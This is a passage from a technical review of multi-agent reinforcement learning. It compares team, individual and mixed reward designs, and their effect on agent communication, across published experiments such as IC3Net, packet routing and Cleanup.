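A fair comparison needs more than one training run per reward. When Urgun and Gungor doubled the training time in their hardest Overcooked kitchen, one of the rewards they compared averaged a return of 101.9, but two of its runs had returns near zero. The extra training also narrowed the gaps between the rewards, so comparing only the shorter runs would have exaggerated the differences.

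Finally, the designer should train a team with each reward both with and without a channel, and measure how much the messages add under each reward. One reward can produce a better team just by teaching each agent its own job faster, and a designer who trains only the two communicating teams can't tell this apart from better communication. With five runs each, the four teams take 20 training runs before any tuning.

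### IC3Net's results

Singh and colleagues ran nearly this experiment in 2018. On every task they trained four systems, five times each, with the same kind of recurrent network and the same algorithm, REINFORCE. Two had no communication channel, and the other two shared internal vectors, as CommNet does. Within each pair, one system trained on the average of all the agents' rewards and the other on each agent's own reward. The communicating system with individual rewards is IC3Net, which also has a learned gate.

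The predator-prey figures are the average number of steps to finish an episode in the mixed setting, so lower is better. The other figures are the percentage of episodes that the team won or, in the traffic junction, finished without a collision.

| Task | Average reward, no messages | Individual reward, no messages | Average reward, messages (CommNet) | Individual reward, messages (IC3Net) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
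| Predator-prey, 5 × 5, 3 predators | 16.4 steps | 16.5 steps | 9.1 steps | 8.9 steps |
| Predator-prey, 10 × 10, 5 predators | 28.0 steps | 28.1 steps | 13.1 steps | 13.0 steps |
| Predator-prey, 20 × 20, 10 predators | 77.4 steps | 75.0 steps | 76.5 steps | 52.4 steps |
| Traffic junction, easy | 30.2% | 29.8% | 93.0% | 93.0% |
| Traffic junction, medium | 3.4% | 3.4% | 54.3% | 89.3% |
| Traffic junction, hard | 47.0% | 35.0% | 50.2% | 72.4% |
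| StarCraft exploration, 50 × 50 map | 18.0% | 35.4% | 9.2% | 64.2% |
| StarCraft exploration, 75 × 75 map | 1.0% | 9.0% | 2.1% | 17.0% |
| StarCraft combat, 10 against 3 | 51.8% | 74.6% | 88.0% | 87.4% |

On the two smaller predator-prey grids, messages roughly halved the search time and the choice of reward made no difference. On the largest grid, messages shortened the search by 22.6 steps under individual rewards and by 0.9 under the average reward. Episodes on that grid stop after 80 steps, so CommNet's average of 76.5 steps means its teams usually ran out of time.

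IC3Net differs from CommNet in both its gate and its reward, so either or both could explain this gap. Singh and colleagues checked by fixing the gate open and keeping the individual rewards. Those predators took 50.2 steps, about two fewer than with the learned gate, a difference within the variation between runs (±3.4). The reward therefore accounts for the whole gap.

The traffic junction gives a cleaner test, because Singh and colleagues kept the gate open from the start and only the reward differed. Agents with individual rewards did better by 35 percentage points on the medium level and 22 on the hard one. The results varied considerably between runs, by ±14.2 points for CommNet on the medium level and ±9.6 for IC3Net on the hard one.

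Without messages, the ranking on the hard level reversed, and the average reward came out 12 points ahead. Singh and colleagues believe the average is a better guide to overall performance when cars can't communicate, but they didn't test this. The crash arithmetic from the last section suggests, more specifically, that averaging helps because it makes a car more willing to wait. These cars see only their own cell, so without messages they can do little except be cautious.

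In StarCraft exploration, ten units look for one enemy unit on a large map. The gap between IC3Net's 64.2% and the 9.2% of the average-reward team with communication is the widest in the paper, but Singh and colleagues report no run with the gate fixed open, so part of the gap could come from the gate. The reward clearly mattered by itself, since individual rewards scored 17 points higher than average rewards when neither team could send messages. Communication lowered the average-reward team's result from 18.0% to 9.2%. On the larger map, IC3Net's result varied by ±15.2 points around 17.0%, which is too much to rank it above the individual-reward team without messages.

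#### The cooperative setting

Singh and colleagues report similar results in the cooperative setting, which adds a headcount bonus, but their figures show a much smaller gap between IC3Net and CommNet. On the largest grid, IC3Net earned an average reward of 21.09 and CommNet 19.99, while the two systems without messages earned 5.77 and 4.99. On the middle grid, CommNet was slightly ahead.

The headcount bonus may have made the average reward easier to learn from. If five of ten predators are on the prey and a sixth arrives, the average reward rises by 0.01 per step in the mixed setting but by 0.06 in the cooperative setting, where the newcomer also raises the reward of the five already there. Another explanation is also possible. The paper reports any one agent's score in the cooperative setting "as they are same", although the reward formula gives predators that are still searching less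 than those on the prey. If the code gave every agent the same reward, IC3Net and CommNet trained on the same signal in this setting and should have scored about the same.

#### Which explanations they tested

Singh and colleagues' main explanation is that an average reward makes credit assignment harder. The run with the gate fixed open is consistent with this explanation because it shows that the reward caused the gap, but it doesn't show how.

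In a recording of a trained CommNet team on the largest predator-prey grid, the agents gathered at one spot and then searched from there together. Singh and colleagues contrast this with people searching a house, who would take different rooms. They suggest that a channel makes gathering easy and that an average reward hides how little gathering earns. This would explain why messages hurt the average-reward team in StarCraft, but it remains a hypothesis.

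They did test their explanation for why the two communicating systems did equally well in combat, where ten marines fight three stronger enemies. They suspected that marines win mostly by staying together and shooting at the same target. A hand-written rule that sent every marine at the closest enemy won 76.6% of battles, though it had a full view of the map and used the game's own path-finding. If simple crowding wins that often, better credit assignment has little left to improve. Each marine's "individual" reward also includes a bonus of 15 when the team wins, so it is less distinct from the team reward than it sounds.

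These results may not fully carry over to other learning algorithms. REINFORCE's noisy updates make it hard to learn from a reward that already mixes ten agents' results. Yu and colleagues' results with StarCraft teams suggest that a modern algorithm such as PPO might close some of the gap that Singh and colleagues measured.

### Tuning each reward separately

*Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Energy Coordination in Demand Response Methods* (Atrazhev, 2023) shows how much the tuning can matter. It describes two comparisons of joint and individual rewards, published with Petr Musilek, in the game level-based foraging. Agents and pieces of food each have a level, and agents standing next to a piece of food can collect it if their levels add up to at least the food's level. Under a joint reward, every agent benefits from each item collected, while under individual rewards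 a high-level agent can gain by taking food alone instead of waiting for its teammates.

The first comparison reused both the settings and the results of an earlier benchmark that had used the joint reward. Most algorithms looked worse with individual rewards, but QMix learned one version of the game in just under 1 million steps, down from 2 million. Atrazhev concluded that neither finding was reliable, since tuning the agents might have recovered the losses.

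For the second comparison, Atrazhev and Musilek tuned seven algorithms separately for each reward and ran ten seeds of each, with episodes of 25 and 50 steps. The games had two or three agents, with either a full view or a view of two cells. Individual rewards now improved MAPPO and QMix but hurt value decomposition and MAA2C, a simpler relative of MAPPO.

Atrazhev attributes this to noise: individual rewards varied more in this game, which helped some algorithms find better policies and destabilised others. In the earlier calculation the team reward was noisier, but with only two or three agents, teammates add little noise. An agent with individual rewards also gets nothing from the food its teammates collect, so its rewards are rarer.

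Atrazhev then applied the same approach to CityLearn, a simulation in which agents control batteries in a group of buildings. MAA2C with individual rewards did best on several measures, including the district's peak demand, while MAPPO did better with the joint reward. For both algorithms, the reward that worked better was the opposite of the one in the earlier task, so a designer has to compare the rewards on the task at hand. The CityLearn evidence is fairly weak, though, because some of the other trained systems did worse than a random agent on some measures.

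None of these algorithms gives agents a message channel, so the results cover credit and noise but not the incentive to communicate.

### Local and global rewards in packet routing

In the next comparison the agents can communicate, and the task has an unusually clear return. Mao, Gong and Xiao (2020), in *Reward Design in Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Packet Routing*, trained routers that each split a flow of data across several paths. The goal is to keep the busiest link in the network as lightly loaded as possible, so the team reward is

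1 − load on the busiest link.

A local reward applies the same formula to fewer links. One version counts only the links attached to the router, and another counts every link that the router's traffic can reach. Suppose a router's own links are at most 60% full, and a link one hop further on, which also carries its traffic, is 90% full. The attached-links reward is 0.4 and the reachable-links reward is 0.1, so only the second reflects the congestion the router is causing.

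Mao and colleagues also tried adding a local reward to the team reward, and adding one whose weight falls to zero during training. They tested each of the seven rewards ten times on three networks. Each cell gives the share of runs that converged, followed by the average load on the busiest link.

| Training reward | Simple network | Moderate network | Complex network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team reward only | 30%, 0.77 | 30%, 0.73 | 10%, 0.80 |
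| Attached links only | 50%, 0.80 | 40%, 0.73 | 30%, 0.75 |
| Reachable links only | 50%, 0.74 | 50%, 0.62 | 20%, 0.70 |
| Team + attached links | 60%, 0.77 | 50%, 0.64 | 50%, 0.72 |
| Team + reachable links | 80%, 0.75 | 90%, 0.68 | 30%, 0.73 |
| Team + attached links, fading | 70%, 0.70 | 70%, 0.67 | 60%, 0.73 |
| Team + reachable links, fading | 90%, 0.73 | 90%, 0.73 | 50%, 0.65 |

The combined rewards converged most often, and the team reward alone did worst on all three networks. Ten runs are enough to establish only the larger differences. If two rewards had the same chance of converging, a gap as wide as three runs against nine would turn up about 2% of the time, and a gap of three against five about 65% of the time. So the combined rewards beat the plain team reward on the simple and moderate networks, but the local rewards may have beaten it by chance.

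The rewards also rank differently on convergence and quality. On the moderate network, the reachable-links reward gave the lowest load, 0.62, but only half of its runs converged. A designer who can train ten times and keep the best run might choose it over a reward that converges nine times out of ten with a load of 0.73.

Mao and colleagues found that in most of the runs where the attached-links reward didn't converge, the most or least loaded link was one of two just beyond a learning router. That router steered traffic onto them, but its reward didn't include them. Results with the fading version were sensitive to the size of the experience store and the speed of the fading, because the algorithm learns from stored experience and a reward stored early in training reflects an old weight. Mao and colleagues therefore recommend the plain sum. They call the experiments preliminary and report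 that combining these rewards with other techniques brought convergence to almost 100% on every network. They kept the communicating design the same throughout, so the study doesn't show how the reward affected the routers' messages.

### Training on both rewards without adding them

Adding individual rewards to the team reward changes the objective, so an agent may pursue its individual reward at the team's expense. Two studies avoid this by using separate networks for the two rewards.

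*Individual Reward Assisted Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) gives each agent two policies. One learns from frequent individual rewards and chooses all the agent's actions during training. The other learns from the rare team reward, using the experience the first collects. Early in training, the algorithm pulls the team policy towards the individual one so that the team policy picks up basic skills. Later, it pulls the individual policy towards the team one so that the agent explores where the team scores. After training, only the team policy acts.

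They judged every method by the team reward alone, and built three small tasks to vary how well the individual reward matched it:

- In a chase, five predators get individual rewards for approaching and touching prey, but the team scores only if at least two touch the same prey. The individual reward is useful but leaves out cooperation. Agents trained on it alone did fairly well, and agents trained on the team reward alone learned almost nothing.
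- In a landmark search, a landmark counts only when two or more agents are there. The individual reward is based on the distance to the nearest undiscovered landmark, so discovering one suddenly exposes an agent to a penalty for the next. Agents stalled to avoid that, and the better conventional methods found only one of the two landmarks.
- In an attack, three agents must reach a landmark much smaller than themselves at the same moment. Their individual rewards include a collision penalty, although they can't all reach the target without colliding. The methods that combined the rewards in one policy started well and then got worse as the conflict began to matter.

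The two-policy method scored highest in all three. In the chase, simply adding the two rewards did worse than using the individual reward alone.

Wang and colleagues also trained teams for 50 million steps in a football simulator, with four seeds per method. The team reward was 1 for a goal, and the individual rewards covered position, shooting, passing and possession. Their method reached six goals per game within 5 million steps, while every other method needed at least 20 million. Agents trained only on individual rewards scored far more early on than agents trained only on the team reward, but their scoring fell after about 15 million steps as they found easier ways to collect the individual rewards. The team-reward agents improved slowly and ended level with the best method. The individual reward would therefore have ranked above the team reward in a study that stopped at 10 million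 steps, but below it in one that ran to 50 million.

Sheikh and Bölöni (2020), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Problems with Combined Individual and Team Reward*, train four bodyguards to escort a VIP through ten bystanders. The team reward penalises exposure to threats, and each guard's own reward penalises standing too close to the VIP or too far away. The usual approach is to combine the rewards with a weight and use MADDPG to train one critic per agent on the result. Sheikh and Bölöni give each guard one policy and train it by adding the updates from two critics, a shared one for the team reward and a separate one for the guard's own reward, so there is no weight to tune.

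They averaged 1,000 test episodes over eight seeds and reported both rewards, which suits a task with two real goals. Rewards closer to 0 are better.

| Scenario | Team reward, blended | Team reward, two critics | Team reward, two critics and add-ons | Own reward, blended | Own reward, two critics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping mall | −7.59 | −6.27 | −4.87 | −1.44 | −0.30 |
| Random landmarks | −7.67 | −6.34 | −4.43 | −1.46 | −0.22 |
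| Street | −3.43 | −2.66 | −2.13 | −1.23 | −0.18 |

Sheikh and Bölöni report gains of 55% in the mall and 73% among the random landmarks. Those figures compare a baseline that blends the rewards with a version that splits the critics and adds two other changes, one that corrects overestimated values and one that replays the most informative experiences more often. Splitting the critics without those additions lowered the penalty by about 17% in both scenarios, which is the fairer figure for the reward design. The effect on the guards' own reward was much larger, because blending the rewards made them worse at the easy skill of keeping the right distance from a moving person.

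In the fourth scenario, which had a single attacker, all the methods protected the VIP about equally well. Neither of these studies tests communication, so they show how to combine two rewards but not how either reward affects what agents tell each other.

### How many agents should share a reward

Radke and colleagues tested their case for smaller reward-sharing groups in an extended version of their two-room world, with two extra rooms that give no reward. An agent on its own got 25.2% of the best possible reward, because it never learned the value of the room that gives no reward itself. A pair sharing rewards got 66.5%, which is close to the most they could have achieved, since about a third of the agents' moves were random by design. Larger teams gained less and less from each added member, and their value estimates for different actions became nearly identical.

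They found the same pattern in two harder games. In Cleanup, apples grow only while someone keeps a nearby river clean, and only picking apples earns a reward. Two or four agents did best over ten training runs, and performance declined beyond four. In Neural MMO, where agents must gather both food and water, groups of two to four did best, and a lone agent never learned to collect both.

In these tests the team was the whole population, so adding a member also meant that more agents shared the resources on the same map. The decline in Cleanup could therefore partly reflect crowding. Radke, Larson and Brecht (2022) avoided this problem in an earlier experiment, *Exploring the Benefits of Teams in Multiagent Learning*, by keeping six agents in Cleanup and changing only how many of them shared a reward, with eight runs per arrangement. Two groups of three and three groups of two both collected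 more apples than six agents sharing one reward. Six agents with purely individual rewards did worst, since most of them waited for someone else to clean.

The smaller groups won because they divided the work better. The best arrangement was two agents cleaning and four picking apples, and the smaller groups usually found it. When all six agents shared one reward, they most often ended up with four cleaners and two pickers. The three pairs were less equal than the two trios because one pair picked while the other two cleaned.

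The same paper works out how much sharing is enough in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Cooperating costs *c* and gives the other player *b*. If an agent meets a teammate with probability ν and teammates split their rewards equally, cooperating pays when

ν ≥ 2*c* / (*b* + *c*).

At *c* = 1 and *b* = 5, the threshold for cooperating is meeting teammates a third of the time. With 30 agents in five teams, an agent meets a teammate only a fifth of the time, so the formula predicts that it will defect. But the agents learned to cooperate with everyone. At *b* = 2 the threshold is two thirds, and they cooperated only with teammates. The formula was too pessimistic at *b* = 5. It leaves out the agents' ability to see which team the other player belongs to.

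*Scaling up Energy-Aware Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Mission-Oriented Drone Networks* (2026) found that drones with individual rewards completed missions more often and in fewer steps than drones with a shared reward, across different grid sizes and numbers of tasks. The gap shrank when rewards were easy to get. The paper attributes the gap to credit assignment, which gets harder with more drones. That matches what Singh and colleagues found on their largest grid eight years earlier.

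### Which design did better on which task

The table sorts the results by the features of a task that a designer can check in advance.

| Feature of the task | Design that did better | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Teammates need an agent's private information, and the agent chooses whether to send it | Team reward | Jha and colleagues: 93% against 13% in number pooling |
| Teammates need private information, and the channel sends it at every step | Individual reward | Singh and colleagues: 89.3% against 54.3% at the medium traffic junction |
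| Any agent can finish the job alone | Level, or individual reward | Jha and colleagues: 91% against 90% in the maze; Singh and colleagues: 35.4% against 18.0% in StarCraft exploration without messages |
| One agent's work pays off only through another's | Shared credit for the intermediate steps | Urgun and Gungor: a return of 65.6 against 0.4 in Overcooked |
| Many agents, and a basic learner | Individual reward | Singh and colleagues: 50.2 steps against 76.5 with ten predators |
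| Several roles to fill | Groups of two or three sharing a reward | Radke and colleagues: six agents in Cleanup |
| An agent affects only part of the system | Team reward plus a local one | Mao and colleagues: 90% of runs converged against 30% |
| Collisions matter, and agents can't see or hear each other | Team average | Singh and colleagues: 47.0% against 35.0% at the hard traffic junction |
| A collision penalty conflicts with the goal | Separate policies for the two rewards | Wang and colleagues: the three-agent attack |

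Most rows are based on a single study, and Yu and colleagues' results show that the team-size row depends heavily on the algorithm. Agents in Radke and colleagues' groups could not send messages, so that study is not evidence that agents would pass information between groups that don't share a reward.

#### Why IC3Net and the number-pooling study disagree

Individual rewards outperformed a shared reward in Singh and colleagues' experiments but failed badly in Jha and colleagues', although agents in both studies depended on one another's information. The results differ mainly because of who decides whether to send a message. At the traffic junction, and in the predator-prey run with the gate fixed open, agents sent messages at every step over a differentiable channel. Individual rewards could not teach them to stay silent, so the agents got clearer credit for their actions without losing any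 communication.

In Jha and colleagues' study, agents chose whether to write each message, and those trained with individual rewards learned not to. Training with the team reward was also easier in that study because the reward covered only four agents, whereas CommNet used its average reward to train up to ten predators with REINFORCE. Each study's conditions were therefore especially hard for the design that performed worse in it.

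If this account is right, individually rewarded teams in number pooling should do far better than 13% when a program broadcasts every agent's number automatically. In mixed predator-prey, a small penalty for each message should make individually rewarded predators close their gates and raise their search time from 52 steps towards the 75 of predators with no channel. Neither paper reports either experiment.
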